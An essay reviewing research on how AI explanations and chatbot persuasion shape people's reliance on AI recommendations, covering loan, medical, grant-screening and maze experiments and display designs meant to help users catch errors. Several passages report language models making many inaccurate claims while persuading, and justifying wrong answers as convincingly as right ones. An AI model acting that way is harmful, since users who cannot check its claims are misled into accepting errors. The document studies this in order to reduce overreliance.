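Hackenburg and colleagues found a similar conflict between persuasion and accuracy in politics. They randomly assigned their models one of eight strategies, such as telling stories, appealing to people's moral values or presenting facts and evidence. Presenting facts worked best, shifting opinions by 10.6 points, compared with 8.3 when the researchers simply told the models to be as persuasive as possible. Some strategies based on psychology, including moral appeals, did worse than that instruction.

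The strategies and models that produced more checkable claims were generally more persuasive, by about 0.3 points per extra claim, but often less accurate. When told to present facts, the March 2025 version of GPT-4o made more than 25 checkable claims per conversation, and 62 per cent were accurate. With other instructions it made fewer than 10, and 78 per cent were accurate. A person talking to the model when it was told to present facts would therefore have read roughly 16 accurate claims and 10 inaccurate ones, compared with at most 8 and 2 otherwise.

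The false claims don't seem to have made the model more persuasive. When the researchers told another model to make up information, it made more inaccurate claims but was no more persuasive. Models that produce many claims quickly may just make more mistakes. But false claims look the same as true ones to a reader who can't check them.

The number of claims may matter less than how well they address the person's reasons. When Costello and colleagues told the AI to be brief in *Just the Facts*, it made about 8.5 fewer claims per conversation. At the political study's 0.3 points per claim, the effect should have been about 2.6 points smaller. Instead, the brief version did slightly better than the full one, and a loss of more than 1.5 points was unlikely. But the two studies covered different subjects, and the 0.3-point figure is a correlation across strategies and models that also differed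 in other ways. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (2026) also found that the number of checkable claims accounted for much of AI's advantage over expert human persuaders, but this too was a correlation.

Hackenburg and colleagues also found conversations 41 to 52 per cent more persuasive than a single message. But the messages were 200 words long, while the conversations averaged seven turns and nine minutes, so the conversations gave people more to read as well as a chance to respond. A better comparison would give each conversation's transcript to a second person with similar views, who would read the same claims in the same tone but wouldn't have chosen the questions or raised the objections. If the first person were still persuaded more, the difference would come from taking part.

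### From changed opinions to accepted advice

A change of opinion alters a decision only if it moves the person past the point where they would decide differently. In the second *Just the Facts* experiment, the full conversation lowered belief by an average of 14.6 points, but only 23 per cent of those who had started above the midpoint ended below it. Yazan and colleagues' participants also differed in how far their confidence in the experts fell, but not detectably in how often they rejected the budget. Small changes of opinion may therefore not affect whether people accept a recommendation, unless many of those people were close to undecided.

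The persuasion experiments also told the model which side to argue for. An AI system that recommends rejecting a loan is not told this, but a user can produce a similar result by asking why the recommendation is right. Kim and colleagues generated their explanations this way, and people rated right and wrong answers as equally well justified. Asking for the best case against the recommendation might give the user more useful information, if the model produces a stronger case when the recommendation is wrong.

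People who receive advice often have evidence that participants in the persuasion experiments weren't given. A loan officer can compare the chatbot's claims with the application, and may learn from earlier cases how often the system is right, whereas someone discussing the moon landings usually has to trust claims about old photographs. False claims should therefore be less effective in a loan decision, provided that the officer checks them. Also, few people screening applications in two and a half minutes would have time for a nine-minute conversation about each one.

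Facts about an AI system can also mislead in a way that facts about the world do not. The explanations in He and colleagues' experiment described how the AI had reached its verdict. A chatbot might correctly tell a loan officer that the applicant's credit history counted most towards a rejection, even if the rejection were a mistake. The officer would still need to judge whether the credit history justified it. An AI that made only accurate claims could therefore still defend a wrong recommendation by describing how it reached its verdict.

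## Finding out why an explanation persuades

If staff accept more wrong recommendations when they come with explanations, an organisation could rewrite the explanations in plainer language, link each claim to its source, or show staff how often the system is wrong. Which of these helps depends on why the explanations persuade people. Plainer language does little for someone who skips checking a recommendation because it takes ten minutes, and someone who never doubted the text has little reason to follow a link.

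Psychologists and economists have proposed several causes. All of them can make people more willing to accept a recommendation, so researchers can't tell them apart by measuring acceptance alone. They need experiments in which the causes would produce different results.

### Fluent text as a cue

Under the elaboration likelihood model, which the psychologists Petty and Cacioppo developed in the 1980s, a message can change minds in two ways. People who are willing and able to think about it weigh its arguments, while those who are tired, hurried or uninterested rely more on surface cues, such as its length or how expert the author seems. A screener with a dozen applications left might therefore take a polished paragraph as a sign of competence. With human authors this inference is often right, because someone who writes clearly about an application has usually read it.

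If fluency is the cause, people who aren't thinking hard should be swayed more by polished wording and less by whether the reasons are sound. Researchers could test this by writing polished and clumsy versions of both sound and unsound reasons, then paying half of the participants for correct decisions to encourage them to think harder. The paid participants should be influenced less by the wording and more by the soundness of the reasons.

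The evidence that text works as a cue is indirect. Steyvers and colleagues' finding on longer explanations fits this account, but experiments with placebo explanations conflict. Forceful wording had no additional effect in Marusich and colleagues' experiment, so if text does work as a cue, ordinary competent prose may already have most of the effect, in which case toning down the adjectives would change little.

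### Coherence as a sign of truth

In Pennington and Hastie's story model, jurors arrange the evidence into a story about what happened and why, then choose the verdict that best matches it. They are more confident when the story is coherent and covers most of the evidence. *Confabulation* (2024) describes a related theory by Fisher, in which people judge a story by its internal consistency and by how well it matches what they already know.

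Fluency and coherence usually go together, but researchers can separate them. They could list three problems with an application, such as no named clinic, a vague product description and no indication of who would pay. They could also write a story in which the product can't reach patients without a clinic, so nobody will pay for it. If coherence makes the story persuasive, it should still persuade people when written in clumsy English, and adding a single fact that doesn't fit should weaken it. The comparison isn't perfect, because the links between the facts are themselves claims that may be false.

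Some evidence supports this account. Kim and colleagues' participants accepted fewer wrong answers when the explanations contradicted themselves. *ARGUS* (2026) analysed 963,253 comments from online debates in which people could mark a comment that had changed their mind. Comments that told a story had 1.86 times the odds of receiving that mark, after allowing for length and author. This is only a correlation, and people may tell stories mostly on subjects where minds are easier to change.

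Details in a story can also make people less sure. In *Fooling Yourself* (Albertazzi, Pin and colleagues, 2026), participants read about thefts in a small town and stated, after each clue, how likely each of two suspects was to be guilty. They knew how often each type of clue would appear if either suspect were guilty. Some clues were equally likely whichever suspect was guilty, so by Bayes' rule they should not have changed participants' estimates. Yet participants revised their estimates after 76 per cent of these clues, by an average of 14 percentage points, and often went back to exactly 50 per cent. When the same story included a message that there was no new information, the average revision was 5 points and almost nobody went back to 50 per cent.

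Accurate but irrelevant details in an explanation could therefore make a reader doubt a recommendation, whether or not the recommendation is right. However, the irrelevant clues in this experiment favoured neither suspect, whereas the details in an AI's explanation tend to favour its recommendation.

### How a story persuades without new data

In *Using Models to Persuade*, Schwartzstein and Sunderam (2019) use a mathematical model to explain why coherent stories can mislead. In the model, a persuader offers an audience a new interpretation of facts it already has. The audience adopts the new interpretation if it makes those facts more probable than the audience's own interpretation does. The audience doesn't take into account that the persuader chose the interpretation after seeing the facts.

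For example, an applicant has run ten pilots of a product. Six succeeded, including the last four, so only two of the first six did. If the chance of success was the same throughout, the best estimate of it is 60 per cent, and the probability of this exact record is

0.6⁶ × 0.4⁴ ≈ 0.0012

An AI system recommends funding the project and explains that the team changed after the sixth pilot. On that story, the best estimates are a success rate of one-third before the change and 100 per cent after it, and the probability of the record is

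(1/3)² × (2/3)⁴ × 1⁴ ≈ 0.0219

The story fits the record about 18 times better than a constant success rate does, and it predicts near-certain success in the next pilot instead of 60 per cent. The applicant has supplied no new results, so if nobody has checked whether the team changed, the whole increase comes from reading the same ten outcomes differently.

The figure of 18 overstates the strength of the evidence because the system chose the date of the change and both success rates to match the record. It would be the right measure if someone had predicted before the first pilot that the rate would be one-third for six pilots and 100 per cent afterwards. Six successes and four failures can occur in 210 orders, all equally likely if the success rate never changed. In 38 of them (18 per cent), a story with a single change improves on the fit of a constant rate by at least as much as this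 one does. Half of those stories describe an improvement and half a decline. A writer who is free to choose the date will therefore often find an impressive story in a record produced by chance.

A fairer comparison, used by Schwartzstein and Sunderam, averages over all the success rates that were possible beforehand instead of choosing the story's rates after seeing the results. For the ten pilots, this reduces the story's advantage from 18 to 4.4 if every rate was equally likely at the start. The story then implies an 83 per cent chance of success in the next pilot, against 58 per cent for a constant rate.

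The date was also chosen afterwards, and the change could have come after any of the first nine pilots. Assuming the sixth pilot failed, averaging over those nine dates reduces the advantage to between 1.4 and 3, depending on the order of the first six results. An advantage of 2 would raise an initial one-in-five chance of a change to one in three. The record supports the story a little, but not nearly enough to make success almost certain.

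A staff list showing that new people joined after the sixth pilot would be evidence for the story, and one showing the same people throughout would rule it out. In *Causal Persuasion* (2026), which models this kind of refutation, the audience never returns to a false story once someone discloses evidence that disproves it. A language model could still replace the story with another, such as a change in the product's design, and that story would need its own check.

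Schwartzstein and Sunderam's model also implies a limit on how far a story can change beliefs. The better a story explains the known facts, the less surprising it makes them, and unsurprising facts give people little reason to change their minds. A persuader who wants to change beliefs a lot usually has to tell a story that fits the facts less well. Private messages help because people with different beliefs find different stories convincing, and the persuader can tell each person a different one. A chatbot can send such messages cheaply, although tailoring added little persuasion in the experiments that tested it.

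In *Narrative Persuasion*, Barron and Fries (2024) tested the model with people playing investors and financial advisers. Each pair saw a company's successes and failures over ten years and knew that the chief executive had changed once, but not when. The adviser sent the investor a story consisting of the year of the change and the success rates before and after it, and the investor then estimated the current rate. Some advisers earned more if the estimate was high, some if it was low, and some if it was accurate.

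Investors' estimates moved in the direction that paid their adviser. In a later part of the experiment, investors chose between an adviser's story and the process that had actually generated the record. They picked the adviser's story 49 per cent of the time, about what random guessing would produce.

To isolate the effect of fit, Barron and Fries had a computer adviser compete with the human one. The computer always gave the true current success rate, but they varied how well the other two parts of its story fitted the record. When those parts fitted well, investors were 7.8 percentage points less likely to choose the human adviser's story. The supporting details changed how people responded to the same claim, as the coherence account predicts. But investors also knew that some computer advisers were more skilled than others, so they may have reasonably taken a good fit as a sign of skill.

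Barron and Fries also tried to protect investors by disclosing the adviser's incentives, asking investors to interpret the record before seeing the story, or giving them private information. None of the three brought the average investor closer to the truth. Asking people for their own answer first may therefore not be enough to protect them from a story that fits the record well.

### The illusion of explanatory depth

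People often think they understand how things work better than they do. Rozenblit and Keil called this the illusion of explanatory depth, after finding that people lowered their ratings of their own understanding once they had to explain a device or a natural phenomenon. An AI explanation might create a similar illusion. A loan officer might read that credit history counted against an applicant, feel that the system now makes sense, and accept its recommendation for that reason.

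This account predicts that explanations raise people's sense of understanding more than their actual understanding, and that people become less likely to accept the recommendation when they discover the gap. The second prediction is needed because someone who overestimates their understanding might still reject the recommendation.

Chromik, Eiband and colleagues (2021) tested the first part in *I Think I Get Your Point, AI!*. They showed people 16 loan requests in a table, with an AI system's estimates of default risk. Participants then saw the same kind of table with each fact shaded according to its SHAP score, and could try out made-up applications. They rated their understanding from 1 to 7 at each stage. The results table shows the average ratings of 107 people who took part online and 40 whom a researcher supervised by video.

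| Stage | Online | Supervised |
|---|---|---|
| After seeing predictions only | 4.33 | – |
| After exploring explanations | 4.75 | 4.60 |
| After writing down how the system worked | 4.61 | 3.95 |
| After a test of their understanding | 4.63 | 4.10 |
| After seeing their test results | 3.64 | 3.73 |

The test had eight questions about what the system would predict. The online group answered 2.66 correctly on average and the supervised group 2.85, compared with 1.86 for guessing. People had learned something, but many had learned less than they thought.

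The experiment doesn't show how much of this overconfidence came from the explanations. The online group already rated its understanding at 4.33 without them, and a poor test result would probably have lowered that rating too. A control group that took the test after seeing only the predictions could have helped isolate the explanations' effect. Chromik and colleagues measured how well people felt they understood the system, not whether they accepted its recommendations, and the explanations were coloured tables rather than prose. A later paper by He and colleagues suggests the same illusion as a reason for overreliance on AI loan advice, but its evidence for this was limited.

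Writing down how the system worked made supervised participants significantly less confident but had little effect on those working online, who also spent less time on it. Just asking busy staff to explain a recommendation might therefore not expose gaps in their understanding. To test whether the illusion of understanding affects acceptance, researchers could quiz some participants and show them their scores before they judge new recommendations. As well as acceptance, they should measure how well participants tell correct recommendations from incorrect ones, because a poor score might make people distrust everything the system recommends.

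### The cost of checking

People may also know that an explanation could be wrong and still decide that checking it isn't worth the effort. In a simple version of this reasoning, a check is worthwhile if

P(wrong) × P(check finds the error) × harm from accepting the error > cost of the check

For example, if a system is wrong 20 per cent of the time, a check finds half of its errors, and accepting an error leads to 20 minutes of extra work, then a check saves up to 0.2 × 0.5 × 20 = 2 minutes on average. If finding the relevant passage in an application takes three minutes, a screener who wants to save time will skip the check. A page reference that cuts the check to 30 seconds makes it worth doing. But if the system is wrong only 2 per cent of the time, a check saves just 12 seconds on average, less than the 30 seconds it takes, so people may miss a larger share of the remaining errors as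 systems improve.

*Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making* (Vasconcelos, Jörke and colleagues, 2023) tested this account in five studies with 731 people. Participants had to find which of four exits led out of a maze, with advice from a simulated AI that was right 80 per cent of the time. The mazes were easy (10 by 10 squares), medium (25 by 25) or hard (50 by 50). Some people saw only the AI's answer, while others also saw its route, either highlighted on the maze or written beside it as directions ("left, left, up, right"). Whenever the AI was wrong, its route went through a wall, so anyone who followed the route carefully could find the error.

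The first study compared highlights with bare answers among 340 people, and the second added 170 people who saw written directions. In a fourth study, 114 people earned either 1 cent or 50 cents for each correct answer. A positive estimate in the table means more overreliance in the first condition than in the second.

| Comparison | Estimate | 95% credible interval |
|---|---|---|
| Bare answer v. highlights, easy maze | 0.16 | −1.68 to 2.17 |
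| Bare answer v. highlights, medium maze | 0.92 | −0.31 to 2.08 |
| Bare answer v. highlights, hard maze | 1.74 | 0.89 to 2.76 |
| Written directions v. highlights, medium maze | 1.63 | 0.56 to 2.78 |
| Written directions v. highlights, hard maze | 1.63 | 0.69 to 2.57 |
| 1 cent v. 50 cents, hard maze | 0.93 | 0.41 to 1.46 |

These estimates are model coefficients, not percentage points. They appear to be differences in log-odds, since comparisons with a group that accepted no wrong answers gave estimates of around 40. If so, the odds of accepting a wrong answer were about five times as high with written directions as with highlights.

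Highlights reduced overreliance only in the hard mazes, where solving the maze alone took much more effort than following a coloured line. People overrelied more with written directions than with highlights because, according to this account, they had to translate each word into a step on the maze. But they overrelied no more with written directions than with a bare answer, so the directions did not help them catch errors, and there was no sign that the directions persuaded them. This also counts against the idea that people trust an answer more whenever it comes with a reason, although a list of directions is a poor test of how people respond to fluent prose.

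In a small exploratory study, the researchers coloured the route blue from the point where it crossed a wall. None of the 15 people who saw this version accepted a wrong answer. This shows that people reject errors they can see, but a real system that could detect where its own route failed would not need to recommend that route. Real explanations, like those about the moles, often contain no error that a lay person can see.

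The effort of checking explains why many explanations don't reduce overreliance. But it doesn't by itself explain why an explanation would increase overreliance compared with a recommendation alone, as written explanations did in Xu and colleagues' mole experiment. To have that effect, the text also has to make people think an error is less likely, or give them a wrong reason that they mistake for evidence. Fluency, coherence or trust in the source could do this.

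Payment doesn't separate these causes either, because the elaboration likelihood model also predicts that people think harder when more is at stake. A better test would keep the text and the payment the same and change only how much effort checking takes. Half of the participants could have the relevant passage open beside the explanation, and the other half would have to search for it. If the effort of checking is the main cause, the first group should accept fewer wrong recommendations than the second and about as many right ones.

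### When people avoid explanations

An explanation can't persuade or inform someone who doesn't open it. Chan (2026), in *Preference for Explainable AI*, studied when people choose to look at explanations. Participants acted as loan officers and decided how to allocate a real $10,000 loan between two unemployed borrowers. An AI system classed one borrower as low risk and the other as high risk. The study had 2,512 participants, according to Rand (2026) in *Employees Aren't Questioning AI Advice Enough*.

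*Explanations on Mute*, the Harvard Business School AI Institute's summary of the December 2025 version of Chan's paper, reports that about 80 per cent of participants chose to see the AI's prediction but only about 45 per cent chose to see an explanation. Some participants received a fixed bonus, and others received a bonus only if the loan was repaid. Those whose bonus depended on repayment were more likely to seek the prediction and less likely to seek the explanation, especially after learning that the explanation might mention race and gender. Altiorem's *Preference for explainable AI* puts the gap between the two groups in avoiding explanations at 8.8 percentage points, and Harvard's summary gives about 10 for a condition that drew attention to fairness. The gap almost disappeared when arbitrary details replaced the demographic ones.

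Chan interprets this as wilful ignorance. A loan officer who doesn't know that race affected the prediction can follow it, earn the bonus and avoid an uncomfortable choice. When participants learned that race and gender had raised a borrower's risk score, they were 7.4 points more likely to move towards an equal split of the money. In this case, the explanation made people less willing to follow the AI because it revealed information they cared about.

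People can also overlook the practical value of an explanation. In a second experiment, participants considered a borrower with a two-year gap in employment whom the AI had labelled high risk. They stated how much they would pay to find out whether the gap had caused the label. They then learned, for free, that the borrower had spent those two years earning a professional certificate. This made the explanation more useful, because a label based on the gap would now deserve less weight. Yet the amount they would pay fell by 25.6 per cent. It rose, by 23.7 per cent, only when the researchers guided them through the reasoning.

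Low demand for explanations therefore doesn't prove that they are useless. But people who open an explanation may have different motives and knowledge from people who don't, which complicates comparisons between them. To measure the effect of an optional explanation, researchers should randomly decide who can open one, then compare everyone who had the option with everyone who didn't, including those who had it but never looked.

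### Reasonable inference from a reliable source

Someone who can't check a recommendation may accept it because the source is usually right, which is often sensible. An explanation can add to this trust if, in the reader's experience, people who give good reasons are right more often. Suppose a human colleague is right 80 per cent of the time, and gives a coherent reason for 90 per cent of right answers but only 45 per cent of wrong ones. By Bayes' rule, hearing a coherent reason should raise the listener's confidence that the answer is right from 80 to 89 per cent.

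If a language model is just as accurate but gives coherent reasons equally often for right and wrong answers, the reader's belief should stay at 80 per cent. A reader who treats it like the colleague ends up 9 points too sure, though the same reasoning would be correct for a human source. Something like this may have happened in Kim and colleagues' experiment, where people rated the justifications for right and wrong answers almost identically.

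If this is the cause, people should accept fewer recommendations as they learn that the system's explanations are just as convincing when it is wrong. To test this, researchers could give participants many cases with feedback, including enough errors to make the pattern clear. Half would see convincing explanations for right and wrong answers alike, and the other half mainly for right ones. Explanations should later raise acceptance only in the second group if people draw reasonable inferences, but in both groups if fluency works automatically.

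In Marusich and colleagues' experiment, explanations raised reliance despite the feedback, but each participant saw only about six wrong predictions, which may not have been enough to learn from. Barron and Fries provide better evidence that trust in the source's knowledge isn't the only reason people are persuaded, because advisers changed investors' beliefs even when both knew the adviser had no extra information. But an investor might still reasonably value a second opinion on a confusing record, particularly since one in three advisers earned more for accuracy.

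### Matching remedies to causes

These causes can operate together. A busy screener may skip a check because it takes too long, and also underestimate the risk because the paragraph reads well. Researchers could vary the wording and how long checking takes in the same experiment, since a remedy for one cause may work only after the other is fixed. The table gives the result that would best identify each cause and the remedy for that cause.

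| Cause | Telltale sign | Remedy |
|---|---|---|
| Fluent text | Polished wording raises acceptance with the same facts, mostly among people who aren't thinking hard | Use plain wording, and express confidence only as far as accuracy supports it |
| Coherent story | Connecting the same facts raises acceptance, and a fact that doesn't fit lowers it | Show rival explanations and the facts that the story leaves out |
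| Illusion of understanding | People feel they understand more than they do, and accept less after seeing their test results | Test understanding and give feedback |
| Cost of checking | Acceptance of wrong advice falls when the evidence is easier to reach | Put the evidence beside each claim |
| Avoidance | People skip explanations that could make a profitable choice uncomfortable | Show important reasons by default and change the incentives |
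| Inference from a reliable source | The effect shrinks as people learn that wrong answers come with equally good reasons | Show how often the system is right, and how often its convincing explanations are wrong |

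## Designing the display so that users can check it

Most of these remedies change what people see next to a recommendation. A display that is easier to check should help users accept more correct recommendations and fewer wrong ones. In signal detection terms, it should raise discrimination (d') without shifting users' general readiness to accept (c).

Suppose a system is right in 80 of 100 cases, and people accept 90 per cent of its right recommendations and 50 per cent of its wrong ones. The table compares two possible redesigns of its display.

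| Display | Right advice accepted | Wrong advice accepted | d' | c |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Current | 90% | 50% | 1.3 | −0.6 |
| Easier to check | 95% | 36% | 2.0 | −0.6 |
| Only less persuasive | 80% | 33% | 1.3 | −0.2 |

Both redesigns reduce accepted errors from 10 to about 7. But the number of correct recommendations people accept rises from 72 to 76 with the display that is easier to check, and falls to 64 with the less persuasive one. The two redesigns would look about equally good in an experiment that measured only overreliance.

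If staff reject too much of a good system's advice, telling them how often the system is right gives them a reason to accept more of it, while a warmer explanation does not.

### One recommendation written twice

Suppose a team applies to MIT Solve with a service that sends pregnant women reminders of their appointments. GPT-4 recommends failing the application because it doesn't deserve a reviewer's time. A flowing explanation might read:

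> Missed appointments fell from 30 to 18 per cent in a pilot with 140 women, but this proposal falls well short of being ready for a reviewer. No clinic has agreed to use the service, so it has no clear route to patients. Its only stated funding is "a mix of grants and fees", so it is hard to see who would pay. A signed agreement with a clinic would change this assessment.

The same facts could also appear as separate claims:

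| Part | Claim | Where to check |
|---|---|---|
| Recommendation | Fail: does not deserve a reviewer's time | |
| Reason | No clinic has agreed to use the service | Page 2: "in talks with several providers" |
| Reason | The application doesn't say who would pay | Page 3: "a mix of grants and fees" |
| Strongest reason against | Missed appointments fell from 30 to 18 per cent in a pilot with 140 women | Page 4: table of results |
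| What would change the answer | A signed agreement with a clinic | Page 6: list of attachments |

The page references help most with checking. If the list on page 6 includes a letter from a clinic, the screener can see within seconds that GPT-4 missed it. The line on what would change the answer also helps, because the screener then knows what to look for.

Splitting the text also exposes a weak inference. The flowing version includes the claim that the service has no route to patients because no clinic has agreed to use it, but the team could send reminders straight to women's phones. The split version leaves this inference out. If the recommendation depends on it, the display should list it as a separate reason that the screener can reject.

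Both versions mention the successful pilot, but the first puts it in a clause beginning with "although", as if the writer had already considered it and judged it insufficient. The second puts it on a separate line, which makes it harder to overlook without adding any information.

Removing phrases such as "falls well short" only makes the text less persuasive, unless GPT-4 uses them more often when it is right. Adding "perhaps" to every claim has the same effect. *Referential Uncertainty in Human–AI Collaboration* (2026) reviews evidence that hedging lowered people's confidence and acceptance without making their decisions more accurate.

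### Evidence beside each claim

Page references help only if users follow them. In Kim and colleagues' online experiment, people clicked on sources only 26 per cent of the time, compared with 64 per cent in a separate study where people thought aloud as they worked.

People looked at the evidence much more often in an experiment that put it on the same screen. In *Show me the evidence*, Warren, Shklovski and colleagues (2026) asked 208 people to assess an AI system's verdicts on eight claims, including one that a windmill never generates as much energy as it took to build. The AI was right about half of them. People could open two evidence documents beside each verdict before choosing whether to use the verdict or do more research. All but three people opened at least one document.

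One group saw written reasons for the verdict and another saw reasons for the AI's uncertainty about it. A third group saw only a sentence restating the verdict and how certain the AI was.

| Text beside the verdict | Right verdicts used | Wrong verdicts used | People who opened all the evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Restatement only | 72.8% | 35.5% | 83% |
| Reasons for the verdict | 76.1% | 39.5% | 57% |
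| Reasons for uncertainty | 71.4% | 32.1% | 55% |

People with written reasons read less of the evidence, but d' was about 1 in all three groups. The reasons may have summarised the documents well enough to replace some of the reading. The experiment could also have missed a modest harm, since use of wrong verdicts rose by 4 points, with a margin of error of about 8 points.

Warren and colleagues conclude that access to evidence helped people evaluate the AI's output, but every group had that access, so the experiment can't show how much it helped. Participants also lost nothing by choosing to do more research, so their low use of the AI's wrong verdicts is hard to compare with results from other experiments. The same experiment appears in *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations*, the source of the correlations between trust and reliance mentioned earlier, so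 the two papers are not independent evidence.

In early trial sessions, the researchers asked people whether each claim was true. Many read the documents and ignored the AI, so the researchers changed the question to make people consider the AI. But it would often be good for an organisation if people judged the case from the evidence, provided they have the time.

Evidence can also persuade people of a wrong answer. In *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance* (Chanda, Wies and colleagues, 2026), 46 physicians each answered 16 multiple-choice questions about skin disease. They first answered alone, then saw an answer from CORA, a system that retrieves medical texts and cites passages from them. They rated whether each passage supported CORA's answer and could then change their own. Their accuracy rose from 70.8 to 82.6 per cent. The table covers the cases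 where only the physician or only CORA was right at first.

| Physician's view of the citations | Switched when CORA was right | Kept own answer when CORA was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| At least one supports CORA's answer | 93 of 121 (77%) | 8 of 23 (35%) |
| None supports it | 17 of 50 (34%) | 23 of 25 (92%) |

Physicians who thought a citation supported a wrong answer usually gave up their own correct answer. Chanda and colleagues warn that a passage about the right disease can make an answer look proven even when the passage doesn't establish it.

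But it made sense for physicians to more often follow answers that seemed supported. In these cases, CORA was right 84 per cent of the time when a physician saw support in its citations and 67 per cent when they saw none. The most worrying figure is based on only 23 cases, and the figures can't show that the citations caused the physicians to switch. There was no group without citations, and a physician who found CORA's answer convincing may have rated its citations more generously.

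A designer can reduce this risk by quoting the exact words a claim depends on. For example, a screener who reads "in talks with several providers" can judge whether a clinic has agreed, whereas a link to a page about partnerships only shows that the topic came up.

More detailed evidence may not change what busy people do. *PaperTrail* (Martin-Boyle, Leckey and colleagues, 2026) tested a display that splits a language model's answer about scientific papers into claims, matches them to evidence in the papers, and marks unsupported claims and omissions. Each of the 26 participating researchers edited one AI-written text with this display and another with ordinary citations. They trusted the model less when using the new display but didn't edit its text more. Martin-Boyle and colleagues attribute this to time pressure and a cluttered screen. Their measure of editing may also have missed corrections,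 because it counted how much of the text changed, and replacing one false number changes very little text.

### Uncertainty shown apart from the prose

If confident wording doesn't indicate accuracy, a system could show its uncertainty separately. In *Not All Uncertainty Is Equal*, Villavicencio, Pan and Wang (2026) compared three ways of doing this. Their 192 participants answered eight difficult medical questions with help from GPT-4o-mini, which was right on four. All groups saw the same answers and could follow links or search the web. One group saw a single uncertainty figure for the whole answer. Another saw a diagram of the arguments for and against the answer, with a figure for each, and a third saw uncertain words shaded red.

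| Uncertainty shown | Right advice accepted | Wrong advice accepted | d' | c |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 82.7% | 51.7% | 0.90 | −0.49 |
| For the whole answer | 76.6% | 55.1% | 0.60 | −0.43 |
| For each argument | 82.0% | 51.9% | 0.87 | −0.48 |
| For each word | 88.6% | 57.3% | 1.02 | −0.70 |

None of the displays clearly improved discrimination, because the differences in d' were within a margin of about 0.4. Shading words significantly raised overall agreement with the AI, for both right and wrong answers. Perhaps people took the unshaded words as confirmed.

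With the diagram of arguments, the drawback was that people checked less. Those who saw it clicked on links for 32 per cent of questions and searched the web for 25 per cent, compared with 56 and 34 per cent among people who saw no uncertainty. One participant saw no need to check because the AI seemed to summarise all the key information. But the model had produced the arguments and uncertainty figures as well as the answer, so reading them didn't replace an outside check. A reference to a page in the applicant's own document avoids this problem because users can check the answer against text the model didn't write.

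People respond to uncertainty figures. Warren and colleagues' participants used 62.6 per cent of the verdicts with high stated certainty and 46.5 per cent of those with low certainty, even though the researchers had chosen the claims so that the AI was right equally often at both levels. The certainty scale was also confusing. For example, the AI judged one claim false with 31 per cent certainty, which would make "true" more likely if the figure were read as a probability.

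A designer should check that a figure predicts accuracy before showing it. A record of past results, such as "expert reviewers disagreed with 46 of the last 200 recommendations to fail on this criterion", may be more useful than the model's stated confidence. *Referential Uncertainty in Human–AI Collaboration* cites an experiment by Rechkemmer and Yin in which people's acceptance of recommendations depended more on the accuracy they had observed than on the system's stated confidence.

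General warnings seem to help users less in telling good advice from bad. *To Rely or Not to Rely?* (2024) tested language-model advice on 400 people, who answered law-school admission questions and estimated quantities from images. They saw the advice with a disclaimer, with uncertain parts highlighted, or without a direct answer. All three approaches reduced overreliance but generally didn't make people better at choosing when to rely on the advice. In some situations, people became more confident after choosing wrongly.

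### Reasons against, and evidence without a recommendation

People may dislike being told about drawbacks. In *Tell Me the Good Stuff*, Ahmad, Hellgren and Said (2025) showed 129 people explanations for film recommendations. Some explanations listed three attractions, while others listed two attractions and a drawback, such as graphic violence. On a scale from 1 to 5, people rated the purely positive explanations 3.38 for satisfaction and the mixed ones 3.02. They also rated the positive ones higher for trust (3.31 against 2.99) and for giving enough information to assess the film (3.44 against 3.18).

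These ratings don't show that leaving out the drawback helped anyone choose a better film. Participants didn't watch the films, and the researchers asked them to judge the style of the explanations. The drawback always came last, and one participant reported losing interest whenever an explanation ended on a negative, so putting it earlier might have reduced the dislike. For a loan or a diagnosis, catching more errors would justify a small loss of satisfaction, but staff who dislike a display may stop reading it.

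If the display gives only one reason against the recommendation, that reason also needs to be serious. If the system always adds a trivial objection, readers will learn to skip it, and the text may look more balanced than it is. Mentioning alternatives is not enough either, as the radiologists' ranked list of five diagnoses showed.

In *Explainable AI is Dead, Long Live Explainable AI!* (2023), Miller proposes giving people evidence for and against several options without recommending any of them. A screener would see the main reasons for passing an application and for failing it, then decide. This removes the recommendation that people might follow too readily, although the evidence the system selects can still favour one option.

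*Towards the New XAI* (Le, Miller and colleagues, 2024) tested the idea in experiments where the system presented positive and negative evidence for each hypothesis. People shown this evidence made more accurate decisions and relied on the AI less than people given a recommendation or an explanation with no recommendation. They also rejected slightly more good advice than people given a recommendation.

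The approach takes more effort. *What Does Explainable AI Mean in Practice?* (2025) says it suits high-stakes decisions by experts with time to explore the options, and notes that people may prefer a simple recommendation. Miller accepts that recommendations may work better for decisions at scale, which would include a first screen of thousands of applications. Withholding part of an answer doesn't always help. According to *AI Watchdog* (2026), partial AI solutions reduced reliance on wrong answers compared with no explanation, but complete solutions reduced it more, perhaps because readers need to see all the steps to find the faulty one.

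### Making people think before they accept

Another approach, called cognitive forcing, is to interrupt people before they accept a recommendation. Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos (2021), in *To Trust or to Think*, tested it with 199 people who chose which ingredient to replace in photographed meals to reduce the carbohydrates. A simulated AI was right on three-quarters of the questions. Some people saw its suggestion and explanation immediately. Others had to ask for them, make their own choice first, or wait 30 seconds.

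| Result | No AI | Shown at once | Cognitive forcing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right ingredient, all questions | 42% | 56% | 57% |
| Right ingredient when the AI was wrong | 49% | 8% | 27% |
| Followed the AI when it was wrong | – | 64% | 48% |

Cognitive forcing substantially reduced overreliance, but when the AI was wrong, people with cognitive forcing still did much worse than people without AI. It also didn't significantly improve overall accuracy. The averages imply that when the AI was right, people chose the right ingredient about 72 per cent of the time if they saw its suggestion at once and 67 per cent with cognitive forcing. On these figures, cognitive forcing made people better at telling good advice from bad but also less ready to accept advice in general, so they rejected some good advice along with the bad.

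People found the system more complex with cognitive forcing (2.95 against 2.64 on a scale from 1 to 5). When the AI was wrong, cognitive forcing made people who enjoy effortful thinking significantly better at choosing both the right ingredient and the best replacement, but it did not significantly improve others' choices. Both groups improved by a similar amount at identifying the ingredient alone.

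This experiment didn't use language-model prose, and cognitive forcing has failed elsewhere. *AI Watchdog* cites an experiment with 373 participants in which three kinds of it didn't reduce the influence of biased AI recommendations on judgements of psychiatric patients' risk of violence.

The most natural form of cognitive forcing is to ask users for their own judgement first, and Xu and colleagues recommend this for doctors. In their experiments on skin disease, half of the participants made a diagnosis before seeing the AI's advice. The others saw the advice first and then reconsidered without it. Final accuracy did not differ significantly between the two orders for either lay people or physicians.

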